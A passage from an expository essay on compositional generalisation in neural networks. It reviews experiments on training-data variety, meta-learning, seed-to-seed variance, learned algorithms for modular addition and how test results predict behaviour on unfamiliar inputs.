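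Wold and colleagues then varied which verbs occur in the second half during training. They measured the variety by its entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log₂ *p*(*v*),

where *p*(*v*) is the share of second halves that contain the verb *v*. If the second half always contains "jump", the entropy is 0 bits. If all eight verbs are equally common there, it is 3 bits. If "jump" fills half of the places and the other seven verbs share the rest equally, it is 2.4 bits. At 0 bits, "jump" never shares a position with another verb, so the data give little sign that it follows the same rules. As the entropy rises, other verbs appear where "jump" does.

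They raised the entropy in two ways. The first was making the proportions of the eight verbs more equal while keeping the number of distinct commands at 6,000. The second was adding verbs to the second half, always in equal proportions, so that two verbs give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. They trained recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers with five seeds each, along with Gordon and colleagues' verb-swapping network.

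All three ordinary architectures did poorly at 1 bit of entropy, became more accurate as entropy rose, and generalised when it was high. At 2 bits, the transformer scored nearly 100% when all eight verbs occurred in unequal proportions, but only about 80% when just four verbs occurred. The network with built-in verb swaps solved the task at every level, including 0 bits. Cutting the transformer's distinct commands from 6,000 to 3,000 made little difference. Wold and colleagues saw no benefit from larger models while choosing settings.

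So an ordinary network can handle a verb in a position where it never occurred, but it needs more varied training examples than a network with the symmetry built in. The task is also easier than the original new-verb split, because "jump" occurs with "twice" and "left" in one half of the training commands, whereas in the original split it occurs only by itself.

Variety seems to matter in vision too. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of data, the diversity of concepts and the share of combinations in training. Generalisation to new combinations came from greater diversity, not from more data alone. Wider coverage led the models to represent an image as a sum of parts, one per concept. Uselis and colleagues proved that a model with this structure can generalise perfectly from a few combinations, much as the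 additive model fills in the missing cells of its table.

### Larger networks and more tasks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) asked whether a plain network needs anything besides more data and more units to generalise compositionally. They first titled the paper *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, but the softer later title, *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, fits the results better.

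They built families of tasks in which each task combines a few modules from a common stock. In the main family, each module is a table of weights *Θ*ₖ, and a task is a small network that adds up the chosen tables:

*f*(*x*) = *Ω* · ReLU(*z*₁*Θ*₁*x* + *z*₂*Θ*₂*x* + …).

Here *z*ₖ is the strength of module *k*, which is zero if the task does not use that module. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and all tasks share the final table *Ω*. With 16 modules, up to three in each task and six possible strengths, there are 125,376 tasks. Redhardt and colleagues trained an ordinary fully connected network on some of the tasks and tested it on the others. The network receives *x* and a description of the task, and must output *f*(*x*).

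Large enough networks predicted the held-out tasks with an *R*² between 0.95 and 1.00 for all six kinds of description, including the list of strengths, a sentence and a set of worked examples. The number of training tasks needed for an *R*² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Given enough data, larger networks generalised better, although they also had more capacity to memorise.

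But the networks did worse when a module never occurred in training, when modules occurred only rarely, or when the modules fell into groups that were never combined with each other. Having a few very common modules did not hurt performance. Redhardt and colleagues show that when the groups never mix, different families of tasks can produce identical training data, so no learner could tell from the data which family was right. The same problem arose for the additive model when its data contained only *f*(1, 1) and *f*(2, 2).

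Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a plain network can approximate any family of this kind with a number of units that grows only linearly with the number of modules. Memorising the family would take exponentially many units. If training tends towards simple solutions, it should therefore arrive at the general solution as the family grows. They do not establish when gradient descent is guaranteed to find that solution.

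Their formal definition of compositional generalisation is close to that of required generalisation. It requires a training distribution for which every setting of the weights that minimises the training loss also minimises the loss over all tasks. The experiments cannot establish this, because they examine only the weights that training found with three seeds. A large enough plain network can have weights that fit the training tasks as closely as one likes but give wrong outputs on the rest. The high scores are good evidence that training avoids such weights when the tasks are varied enough, at least on synthetic tasks of this sort.

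Increasing model size has helped less when the variety of the training data was not controlled. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues of language models that translate sentences into formal representations of their meaning. When the models were trained further on the task, larger ones generally did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. Larger models did do better when the models were instead given examples in the prompt, but smaller models with further training still outperformed them.

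### Practice with many small languages

Training can also make recombination itself the skill that the network practises. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used a standard transformer with 1.4 million weights and a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. Instead of learning one language, the transformer trains on a stream of small tasks, or episodes:

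1. A program makes up a small language at random. Four words each stand for a coloured circle, and three others are functions that repeat or rearrange the circles of the words around them.
2. The program generates 14 study examples, each a phrase with its sequence of circles, and ten further phrases as queries.
3. The transformer receives a query and all the study examples together as one input, and outputs a sequence of circles.
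4. The optimiser compares this output with the target and adjusts the weights.
5. The next episode uses another language, in which the same word can have a different meaning.

Since "dax" may mean red in one episode and be a function in the next, storing a meaning for "dax" in the weights doesn't help the transformer. It does well only if its weights let it infer the meanings from the study examples and combine them. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes. After that the weights stay fixed, and all the information the transformer gets about a new language comes from the input.

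In the test language, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" makes the circle before it appear three times, so "dax fep" gives red, red, red. "Blicket" places the circle after it between two copies of the one before it, so "wif blicket dax" gives green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps the sequences on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" gives blue, green, red, green. The study examples show the fourth colour word only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN.

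Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people online. People gave the correct sequence for 80.7% of the queries, and the transformer did so for 82.4%. On queries that needed longer outputs than any study example, people were correct 72.5% of the time and the transformer 77.8%.

These scores are close partly because of the training. Lake and Baroni wanted to model human mistakes as well as successes, so they sometimes replaced the correct target with one that misapplied a rule, at about the rate they had observed in people. The scores also come from the most systematic of ten runs. That run answered every query correctly when Lake and Baroni took its most probable answer instead of sampling one, which is stronger evidence of skill than the match with people.

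The kinds of error that the transformer and people made matched less closely. The transformer translated each word as a single circle, as if no word were a function, in 56.3% of its errors, while people did so in 24.4% of theirs. A symbolic model with the correct grammar and similar human biases predicted people's answers about as well as the transformer did. The transformer had a clear advantage only in a second experiment, in which people guessed the meanings of phrases without any examples.

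The method also made a large difference on SCAN and on COGS, a test that requires translating English sentences into logical formulas. Both columns show error rates for transformers:

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, ordinary test commands | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| SCAN, new verb "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, new combinations with "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, new combinations with "opposite right" | 100.00% | 0.06% |
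| COGS, new uses of words | 6.08% | 0.87% |

Replacing recurrent networks with transformers did not solve the "jump" problem, as the first column shows. The models in both columns used standard transformer components, although the meta-learning version processed the study examples in separate modules because of their length. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training.

For these benchmarks, Lake and Baroni reassigned the meanings of existing words from one episode to the next during training, so that "walk" might mean JUMP in one and RUN in another. To do this, they had to know which words can trade meanings, which is much the same knowledge that Gordon and colleagues built into their architecture. The method works like data augmentation, in that the network learns the symmetry from examples and the design does not enforce it. Like that architecture, it does not prepare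 the network for longer sequences, because swapping meanings never makes a sequence longer. The error rate was 100% on SCAN's length split and on the COGS sentences with new and more complex structures.

### Critics of the meta-learning result

Lake and Baroni presented their result as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) reject this claim on three grounds in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*.

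Goodale and Mascarenhas first argue that systematic behaviour does not explain systematicity. Suppose a group of minds has a language with exactly four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A mind could store them as a list and behave perfectly, but the list would not explain why every mind in the group has all four sentences rather than only three. Goodale and Mascarenhas say that Lake and Baroni never show how meta-learning guarantees systematic behaviour or explains it where it occurs.

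Goodale and Mascarenhas are right that the architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity, since a transformer with ordinary training fails on "jump". Their argument about what explains systematicity is less convincing. When the meanings change in every episode, weights that treat one word as a special case tend to produce errors, and training moves away from them. This is at least part of the account Chalmers wanted of how a network becomes systematic. Training of this kind still allows gaps in systematicity, but so does a symbolic system, as Goodale and Mascarenhas concede.

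Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that the training languages covered a limited range. Every language had four colour words and three functions, and a function could return at most eight circles, so training could include a word meaning "repeat five times" but not one meaning "repeat nine times". They report that Lake and Baroni's transformer struggled with rules even slightly outside this range and generalised worse there than model-agnostic meta-learning, an older method that prepares a network's starting weights and then trains them further on each new task. The transformer has to handle a new language without changing any weights.

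Lake and Baroni had largely conceded this point in 2023. They wrote that meta-learning succeeds when a new episode resembles the training episodes, but does not by itself enable a standard network to generalise to episodes unlike them. They also reported that their best run could infer some rules that had not occurred in training, so the remaining dispute is about how far beyond its training episodes such a network can generalise.

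The last objection is the most damaging, because it concerns languages like those the transformer trained on. Goodale and Mascarenhas found unsystematic behaviour when they tested problems within the training range, changes to details that should not matter (such as which arbitrary symbol has which meaning), and different grammars. They also note that the main comparison with people used only one set of three rules, with changing labels. The score of 82.4% is therefore weak evidence about other rules, even ones the training program could have generated.

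People make mistakes too, so the pattern of a learner's errors is better evidence of whether it is systematic than the errors alone. A learner that always treats "twice" as "thrice" has learned the wrong rule but applies it consistently. One that makes this mistake with red circles but not with green ones has no general rule for "twice", even if its average score is higher. The recurrent network that made errors on "turn left" had a similar fault, which its average score also hid.

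### Language models and ARC-AGI

Large language models train on text far more varied than SCAN, and the experiments on entropy and coverage suggest that this variety should help them recombine words. This is hard to check because, as Wold and colleagues note, researchers usually cannot measure how the parts and their combinations are distributed in real text.

Controlled tests of pretrained models have given mixed results. In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported preliminary experiments suggesting that systematicity was still a challenge, or at least an open question, for GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. The 2026 tests by Altabaa and colleagues concerned longer inputs more than new combinations, but GPT-5 succeeded when it could reason in writing, which suggests that a test allowing only direct answers can underestimate what a whole system can do.

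Image models show similarly mixed results. Uselis and colleagues found that DINO and CLIP handled new combinations of concepts better than chance but imperfectly. Redhardt and colleagues asked four image generators for scenes that combined several concepts. The generators succeeded more often on the kinds of scene whose concepts a linear decoder could recover from the models' hidden activations.

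Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, which greatly weakens the argument that Eponon and colleagues drew from low scores. One set of weights that solves such puzzles is enough to refute the view that an architecture cannot solve them. Low scores could never have proved that view, because they came from particular weights. But a high score does not show that the architecture guarantees success, or that another training run would achieve it.

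A test score also does not show what kind of generalisation took place if outsiders do not know the training data. In SCAN, anyone can check that "jump" occurred only by itself in training. For a commercial language model, a puzzle that looks new might combine parts that were already paired in many similar training puzzles, which would require only weak systematicity. Keeping the test puzzles private prevents a model from memorising them, but it does not rule out training on similar ones. As in Lake and Baroni's episodes, enough of this training could make a new puzzle a familiar kind of problem. The model would still have gained a real skill, but its score would be poor evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle.

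## Reliable and accidental emergence

Incidental generalisation is reliable if nearly every run of a training procedure produces it, and accidental if only some runs do. Reliability is a property of the whole procedure, including the data and the optimiser, so it can't be determined from one trained network. The plain network that recognises sideways hammers might come from a procedure that succeeds in all of a hundred runs or in only one, and its answers would be the same in either case.

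Establishing reliability takes many runs. If each run uses a different random seed and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is *p*ⁿ. Three runs would all succeed about 5% of the time even if *p* were only 0.37. The same is true of ten runs if *p* is 0.74, and of a hundred if *p* is 0.97. Three successful runs are therefore weak evidence that a fourth will succeed.

### One hundred copies of BERT

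In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the early language model BERT 100 times, which means they trained the pretrained network further on a particular task. The runs all began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added layer that gives the answer.

The task, called MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A network can often succeed by answering "follows" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. McCoy and colleagues therefore also tested the networks on HANS, which includes many questions where shortcuts like this fail. Guessing would score 50% on HANS.

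| Test | Inference that the network should reject | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI questions | (various) | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer, so the lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Phrase after the subject | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors, so the doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
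| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers, so the senators helped the managers | 0% | 4% | 1% |

This spread did not show up in the ordinary scores. On MNLI, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average, and all 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 questions. Someone who had trained a single copy could have concluded, depending on the copy, that BERT handles swapped subjects moderately well or that it cannot handle them at all.

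The copies also failed reliably on passive sentences. Every copy accepted nearly all the correct inferences from these sentences and nearly all the reversed ones. Performance varied between copies on swapped subjects, but even the best copy did only modestly better than guessing, so none had mastered the construction.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later study in which Juneja and colleagues grouped the same 100 networks by their weights. Networks belonged together if the weights of one could be gradually changed into those of another without passing through much worse networks. This produced essentially the same two groups as sorting the networks by their scores on questions where the word-overlap shortcut fails. Training had apparently led to separate regions of weight space, one for networks that used some grammar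 and one for networks that relied on the shortcut.

### Underspecification in image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by training networks that differed only in their random choices and giving them stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal how a network generalises. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from scratch. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, from one pretrained network. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations between copies, in percentage points:

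| Photographs | ResNet-50 accuracy | BiT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings and positions | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' accuracy varied 24 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on altered ones, and accuracy on one kind of alteration poorly predicted accuracy on another. All the copies did poorly on pixelated photographs, however, so most of the drop in average accuracy from 75.9% to 19.7% was common to all of them. The random seed accounts for the differences around that low average.

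Models with similar average scores can still disagree on individual inputs. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different labels to 51% of the photographs with unusual settings, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. For BiT, the figures were 25% and 9%.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a medical system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. They compared ten copies that differed only in their starting weights for fine-tuning. The copies' accuracy varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the ordinary test set. Two of the copies gave probabilities that were almost equally well calibrated for the four familiar camera types, but their calibration differed clearly on the new one.

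A developer cannot solve this by training many copies and keeping the one with the best ordinary score. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes fine-tuning the smaller of two versions of BERT 1,000 times on another language task. The copies that scored in the top 15% on one set of ordinary questions beat the average by only 0.09% on a second set. Their lead on the first set was mostly luck with those questions, so it would be a poor predictor of how they handle unfamiliar ones. The larger version's scores varied more and were more closely related across the two sets.

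### Success rates in newer models

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a later study by Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), used enough seeds to show how results were distributed across them. Training language models from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they started from pretrained Qwen2.5 models, reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the whole model further. They used 80 seeds for each training mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

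When 5% of the data were exam questions, most copies of the model with 0.5 billion weights scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one still close to zero and the other at 25% or more, the score for guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around the guessing level or better. A model with 1.5 billion weights reached that level consistently with only 10%. A larger share of exam questions or a larger model therefore made an accidental ability reliable, although it was mostly the ability to answer in the right format. The split was not visible in the copies' general training loss, which formed a single smooth cluster.

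Making networks larger does not always make training runs agree. Zhao and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. The three-layer networks scored around 70% on unfamiliar sentences. Most of the six-layer networks scored 100% but some scored 0%, so an average score would describe hardly any of them. The larger networks applied a rule more consistently, but the seed still affected which rule they applied.

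In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine new seeds for each size. Training generally followed a very similar course across seeds, though a few runs were outliers. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares the internal organisation of a small language model across four seeds and finds strikingly similar large-scale structure, but it examines only one seed closely.

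A training procedure can affect one ability reliably and another unreliably. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies models with 3 billion weights that are trained first on an artificial language of nested symbols and then on ordinary text. Across three seeds, the artificial language raised the average score on a range of tasks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Its effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. A researcher who ran only one seed might have reported that the artificial language helps grammar, or that it harms it.

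### How training data make a rule reliable

Forming questions shows why training runs split between rules. To turn "the dog that can't swim can run" into a question, English moves the main verb's auxiliary, giving "can the dog that can't swim run?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "can't the dog that swim can run?" Both rules give the correct question for "the dog can chase the cat that can't swim". Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, used only questions that fit both rules in training, then tested the networks on sentences where the rules differ. A network scores 100% if it follows English grammar and 0% if it follows the simpler rule.

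Qin and colleagues also trained the networks to copy statements, and varied which statements they used. They trained 50 networks from different random seeds on each version of the data, and every network scored 100% on ordinary test questions. All 50 networks failed to learn the English rule when no copied statement had a clause in the middle, like "that can't swim" in the first example, but networks strongly favoured it when every copied statement had one. To predict the next word in such statements, a network has to keep track of which verb belongs to which noun. Qin and colleagues argue that a tree-like analysis of the sentence is an efficient way to do this, and that it then carries over to questions.

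With a mixture of both kinds of statement, the outcome depended more on the seed. Some runs settled on the English rule, some on the simpler one, and others on neither. Networks also tended to memorise when the training data had few sentence structures, became unstable at intermediate variety, and settled on a general rule when there were many structures. This fits the earlier finding that more varied verbs in SCAN commands improve generalisation, and it suggests that accidental generalisation is often a sign that the data only weakly favour the right rule.

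### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Even if every run gives the right answers, the networks may not represent the parts of a sentence systematically. Vegner and colleagues distinguish behavioural systematicity, which is correct performance on new combinations, from representational systematicity, in which the internal codes have parts that the network can recombine. Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised networks with unrelated codes for John as subject and John as object. Such a network could still answer correctly about both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" if it had learned enough about each role.

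Vegner and colleagues compare this with a problem in animal psychology. In one task, an animal sees two identical shapes and must choose another identical pair over a mixed one. Success seemed to show that the animal understood "same" and "different". Experiments by Young and Wasserman showed that some animals responded to how varied the set of items was, without comparing the items themselves. A test of systematicity can mislead in the same way if a network can pass it with a strategy the test's designers did not consider.

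A network can also have systematic representations and still give wrong answers. One part may encode a sentence correctly while a later part fails to use that encoding. Sometimes the test causes the errors. The COGS test seemed to show that networks could not turn sentences with new structures into logical formulas. The same networks did much better on a revised version that removed irrelevant symbols from the required output and changed other details that do not affect meaning.

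Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims about systematicity need evidence from inside the network. That standard is reasonable for anyone answering Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose argument was about mental representations. It would be too strict for someone who only wants to know whether a network translates a fixed list of commands correctly, because they could test the whole list. Internal evidence becomes more useful when nobody can test all the inputs.

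### Two ways to add on a clock

Addition on a clock face is simple enough for researchers to examine the whole mechanism. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2, because the count starts again after 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on the same task with 59 numbers. The networks learned to place the numbers around circles, and the paper describes two ways of using a circle to add:

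- The Clock method adds angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The sum is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.
- The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 8 and 6 it lies in the direction 210°, and doubling that angle again gives 420°, or 60°.

The Pizza method works poorly when two numbers are opposite or nearly opposite each other on the circle. The halfway point between them is |cos(*d*/2)| from the centre, where *d* is the angle between the two numbers. For 1 and 7, *d* is 180° and the halfway point is the centre itself, which has no direction. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

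Zhong and colleagues tested this account by intervening on two trained networks, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. When they removed all but one of the circles from the constant-attention network's codes for the numbers, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, with no correct answers at certain distances between the two numbers, as the Pizza method predicts. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention scored 100% with three circles, and with one circle its accuracy did not depend on the distance.

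These interventions show that the circles helped to cause the answers, which merely finding circles in the codes would not have shown. They covered the task's 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers, so they give a good account of the whole task. They cannot show what either network would do with a sixtieth number, because each number has its own learned code and training would never have adjusted the new number's code.

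Zhong and colleagues concluded that small differences in a network's settings or starting weights can change which algorithm it learns. Two 2025 papers with several authors in common dispute how different the algorithms are. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) treat Clock and Pizza as two ways of carrying out the same abstract procedure, in which groups of units each narrow down the possible answers and the network combines their results.

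Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock method does not arise in practice. They examined hundreds of newly trained networks and the two that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the published Clock network, the inputs to the first hidden layer after attention formed the same disc-shaped pattern as in the Pizza network. A different design that keeps the codes of the two numbers separate instead of adding them produced a doughnut shape. They regard the disc as a flattened doughnut and count all these networks as using the same family of representations.

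Whether two runs produced the same mechanism therefore depends on how detailed the description is. The shared disc is good evidence of a common step, but the two published networks made different errors when Zhong and colleagues removed circles. This kind of difference may never affect the answers of an unaltered network, but it could matter if someone compressed the network or trained it further.

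### Symbol-like mechanisms in language models

Large language models are harder to study because nobody can list all their inputs. Researchers often begin by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Vegner and colleagues cite work in which probes recovered properties irrelevant to the task.

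Interventions give stronger evidence. The survey describes two 2024 studies, by Todd and colleagues and by Merullo and colleagues, that extracted components of a trained network and used them in other contexts, with predictable effects on the output. If a component for some operation works on inputs other than those it came from, it behaves somewhat like a symbol in a program. Feng and Steinhardt, also in 2024, found that large enough language models use particular vectors to link the things a text mentions. These vectors could be how such a model keeps track of who did what to whom. But the sentences in their experiment used verbs whose subject and object could not be swapped, so it did not test whether the mechanism supports both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".

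Other studies in the survey found mechanisms that worked only on familiar inputs. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on tasks that combined a few hidden variables. They could recover the variables from its internal activity, but the network did not use them when the variables were combined in new ways, and it failed on those tasks. It succeeded only after the researchers added a second network that received the recovered variables directly.

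Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi routes in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn very well, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads. When they forced it to take detours, it produced far fewer valid routes. An accurate internal map would have allowed it to recover. Ordinary routes did not reveal the map's errors because they rarely depended on the parts that were wrong.

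### Whether a learned rule is as real as a built-in one

A natural objection is that this history does not matter once training is over, because a finished network is a fixed program. In the ring example, the free linear map computes the same output as the convolution for every input once training has set its weights correctly. Hadley made a similar point when he compared a network's weights with a classical system's algorithms. On this view, a rule learned in training is as real as one built in by a designer.

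This argument is correct for a finished network that really has the rule. It would be odd to say that the convolution follows a rule and the linear map only appears to. The three remaining differences concern what people can know about the rule and what may happen to it later.

The designer of the convolution knows before training that it will treat every position alike. Nobody can know this about the linear map from its design alone, but when a behaviour emerges reliably, earlier training runs are evidence that it will emerge again. After all 80 copies of the smaller Qwen2.5 model had learned the answer format, it was reasonable to expect that an eighty-first would, but only with the same model and a similar mixture of data. With half as many exam questions, the same procedure produced both successes and failures. When generalisation is accidental, the developer has to train the network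 and test it to find out whether it generalises.

Further training creates a second difference. Suppose that both ring networks now train on one new example, which moves a number in the first position two steps instead of one. The convolution has to use the same weights everywhere, so it keeps its symmetry through further training and now moves every number two steps. The linear map changes only the four weights that lead from the first position and still moves the other numbers one step, so it loses its symmetry. Which network is right depends on whether the two-step rule applies everywhere. If it does, the linear map is wrong in the other three positions. If the first position is an exception, the convolution is wrong in those three positions instead.

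A network can lose a rule it has learned even without new data. Qin and colleagues tested their networks every 2,000 training steps and found that, in some runs, accuracy on unfamiliar questions rose and fell repeatedly while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed stable. They measured this instability as the average size of the change in accuracy between successive tests. A developer who stopped such a run when accuracy on unfamiliar questions was high would have a network with the English rule, but might lose the rule by training for another 2,000 steps. Only the runs that settled on one rule were stable, and some of these settled on the wrong one.

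Fine-tuning on a new task is a harsher test, because training on the new data may not favour keeping the old rule. The BERT experiment shows how much can depend on fine-tuning, since all 100 copies began with the same pretrained weights. It does not show whether the weaker copies had lost knowledge of grammar or kept it without using it. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar sensitivity for cognitive biases, which are human-like errors of judgement in a model's answers. When a model was fine-tuned on the same instructions with three seeds, some biases were nearly absent with one seed and strong with another. Averaging over the seeds recovered a stable pattern, so the pretrained model had a lasting influence, but a single fine-tuned copy can differ from that average.

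The third difference concerns unfamiliar inputs. A network may follow a learned rule on the inputs where someone found it but not on others. The taxi network's map, for example, was accurate enough for ordinary routes but not for detours. Built-in rules have limits too, but a designer can work them out in advance, as with the four-way network and tilted hammers. The limit of a learned rule depends on weights that nobody chose. In the ring example, one can find it by reading all sixteen weights, but in a language model, researchers have to find the mechanism and then test it on new inputs.

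## Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a warehouse has installed a camera that takes its photographs sideways, and the owner wants to know how well a network will label the tools in them. She can argue from the network's design or from its test results. For the four-way network, which averages its results over the four quarter-turn orientations, the argument from design has three premises:

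1. The code implements the symmetry. Whatever the weights, a quarter turn of the photograph leaves the output unchanged.
2. The world has the symmetry too. A quarter turn never changes the correct label.
3. The network labels 98% of upright photographs correctly.
4. So it labels 98% of the same photographs correctly when they are sideways.

The plain network needs an argument from training:

1. The network labelled 98% of a test batch of sideways photographs correctly.
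2. The new camera's photographs resemble that batch in the respects that matter.
3. So the network will probably label about 98% of them correctly.

If the premises of the argument from design are true, its conclusion must be true. Wang's proof of constant error is a general version of this argument. The argument from training is weaker because nobody chose which similarities between inputs matter. That depends on the network's weights, and two photographs that look alike to a person may differ in a feature the network uses.

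### Checking an argument from design

An engineer can establish the first premise by proving that each layer respects the symmetry and then testing the code with random weights on random inputs. The outputs for an image and its turned copy should differ by no more than rounding error. Random weights make a better test than trained ones, because a trained network may compensate for a faulty layer on familiar inputs. The test also has to cover every step between the camera and the label. If the software crops the bottom strip of each photograph to remove the date, it removes a different part of the tool when the photograph is sideways, and the guarantee no longer holds for the whole system.

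The second premise is about the task, so inspecting the code cannot establish it. A hammer is still a hammer after any number of quarter turns, but a 6 becomes a 9 after two. A four-way network for handwritten digits would therefore have to give the 6 and the 9 the same label.

Training data may not settle the second premise either. Aguilar and colleagues compare the function sin(*x*), which repeats every 2π, with a polynomial that closely imitates it between −π and π:

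*x* − *x*³/6 + *x*⁵/120 − *x*⁷/5,040 + *x*⁹/362,880.

The two differ by at most 0.007 in that range, but at *x* = 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. A design that forces the output to repeat every 2π is right if the data came from the sine and badly wrong if they came from the polynomial, with almost the same training error in both cases. A few labelled examples from outside the range could refute the assumption of periodicity.

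An ordinary test can check the third premise, but the conclusion then covers only rotated copies of photographs like those in the test. If the new camera also hangs in a dim corridor, the architecture accounts for the rotation but not for the dim light, so the owner also needs an argument based on the network's training.

### What 300 successful tests show

Suppose the plain network makes no mistakes on 300 photographs picked at random from those the warehouse now takes. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1% this is 4.9%, so the owner can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

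That bound applies only to the distribution the sample came from. Suppose 0.1% of the photographs show tools in plastic wrapping, and the network always fails on these and never on anything else. The sample will contain no wrapped tools with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. The bound is still correct, since the true failure rate is 0.1%. But if the warehouse then changes its supplier and half of the tools arrive wrapped, the failure rate rises to 50%.

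The owner would need a random sample of about 3,000 photographs for a 95% chance of including at least one wrapped tool. Photographing ten wrapped tools on purpose would take less work, but she would first have to think of wrapping as a case to test. If the rare photographs were sideways instead, the four-way network's results on upright photographs would also apply to them.

When the proportions of familiar kinds of input change, a developer can reweight old test results instead of collecting new ones. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the standard method, importance weighting, which multiplies each labelled result by how much more common such inputs have become. Each result for a wrapped tool would count 500 times, because the share of wrapped tools has risen from 0.1% to 50%. If the sample contains no wrapped tools, the method cannot estimate performance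 on them. It also assumes that the correct label for a given input has not changed.

The first premise of an argument from training fails if the developer used the test to choose the network. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for correcting networks that rely on misleading cues. In all but one of its datasets, each rare group had only two examples for choosing between versions of a network, and the chosen versions scored much higher on these data than in later tests. A network that guesses at random between two labels has a 25% chance of getting both examples right, and among ten such networks there is a 94% chance that at least one does.

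### Accuracy on the line

Developers often lack labelled examples of the inputs that worry them, so researchers have looked for other ways to predict accuracy on such inputs. Ordinary test accuracy turns out to be a good predictor in many cases. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, used more than 3,000 models, ranging from simple nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers. They tested each model on data like its training data and on data that differed in some way. They plotted the two accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and measured how closely the points followed a straight line:

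| Training data | Unfamiliar test data | *R*² of the line | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | A new collection made in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | A new collection made in a similar way | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in other places | 0.881 | 66 |
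| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 0.536 | 63 |

On the small photographs, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line without shifting the line. Miller and colleagues call this pattern accuracy on the line. Models that follow it can still do better on one kind of data than on the other. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a fitted line for another new version of CIFAR-10, which implies that a model with 95% ordinary accuracy will score about 88% on that version.

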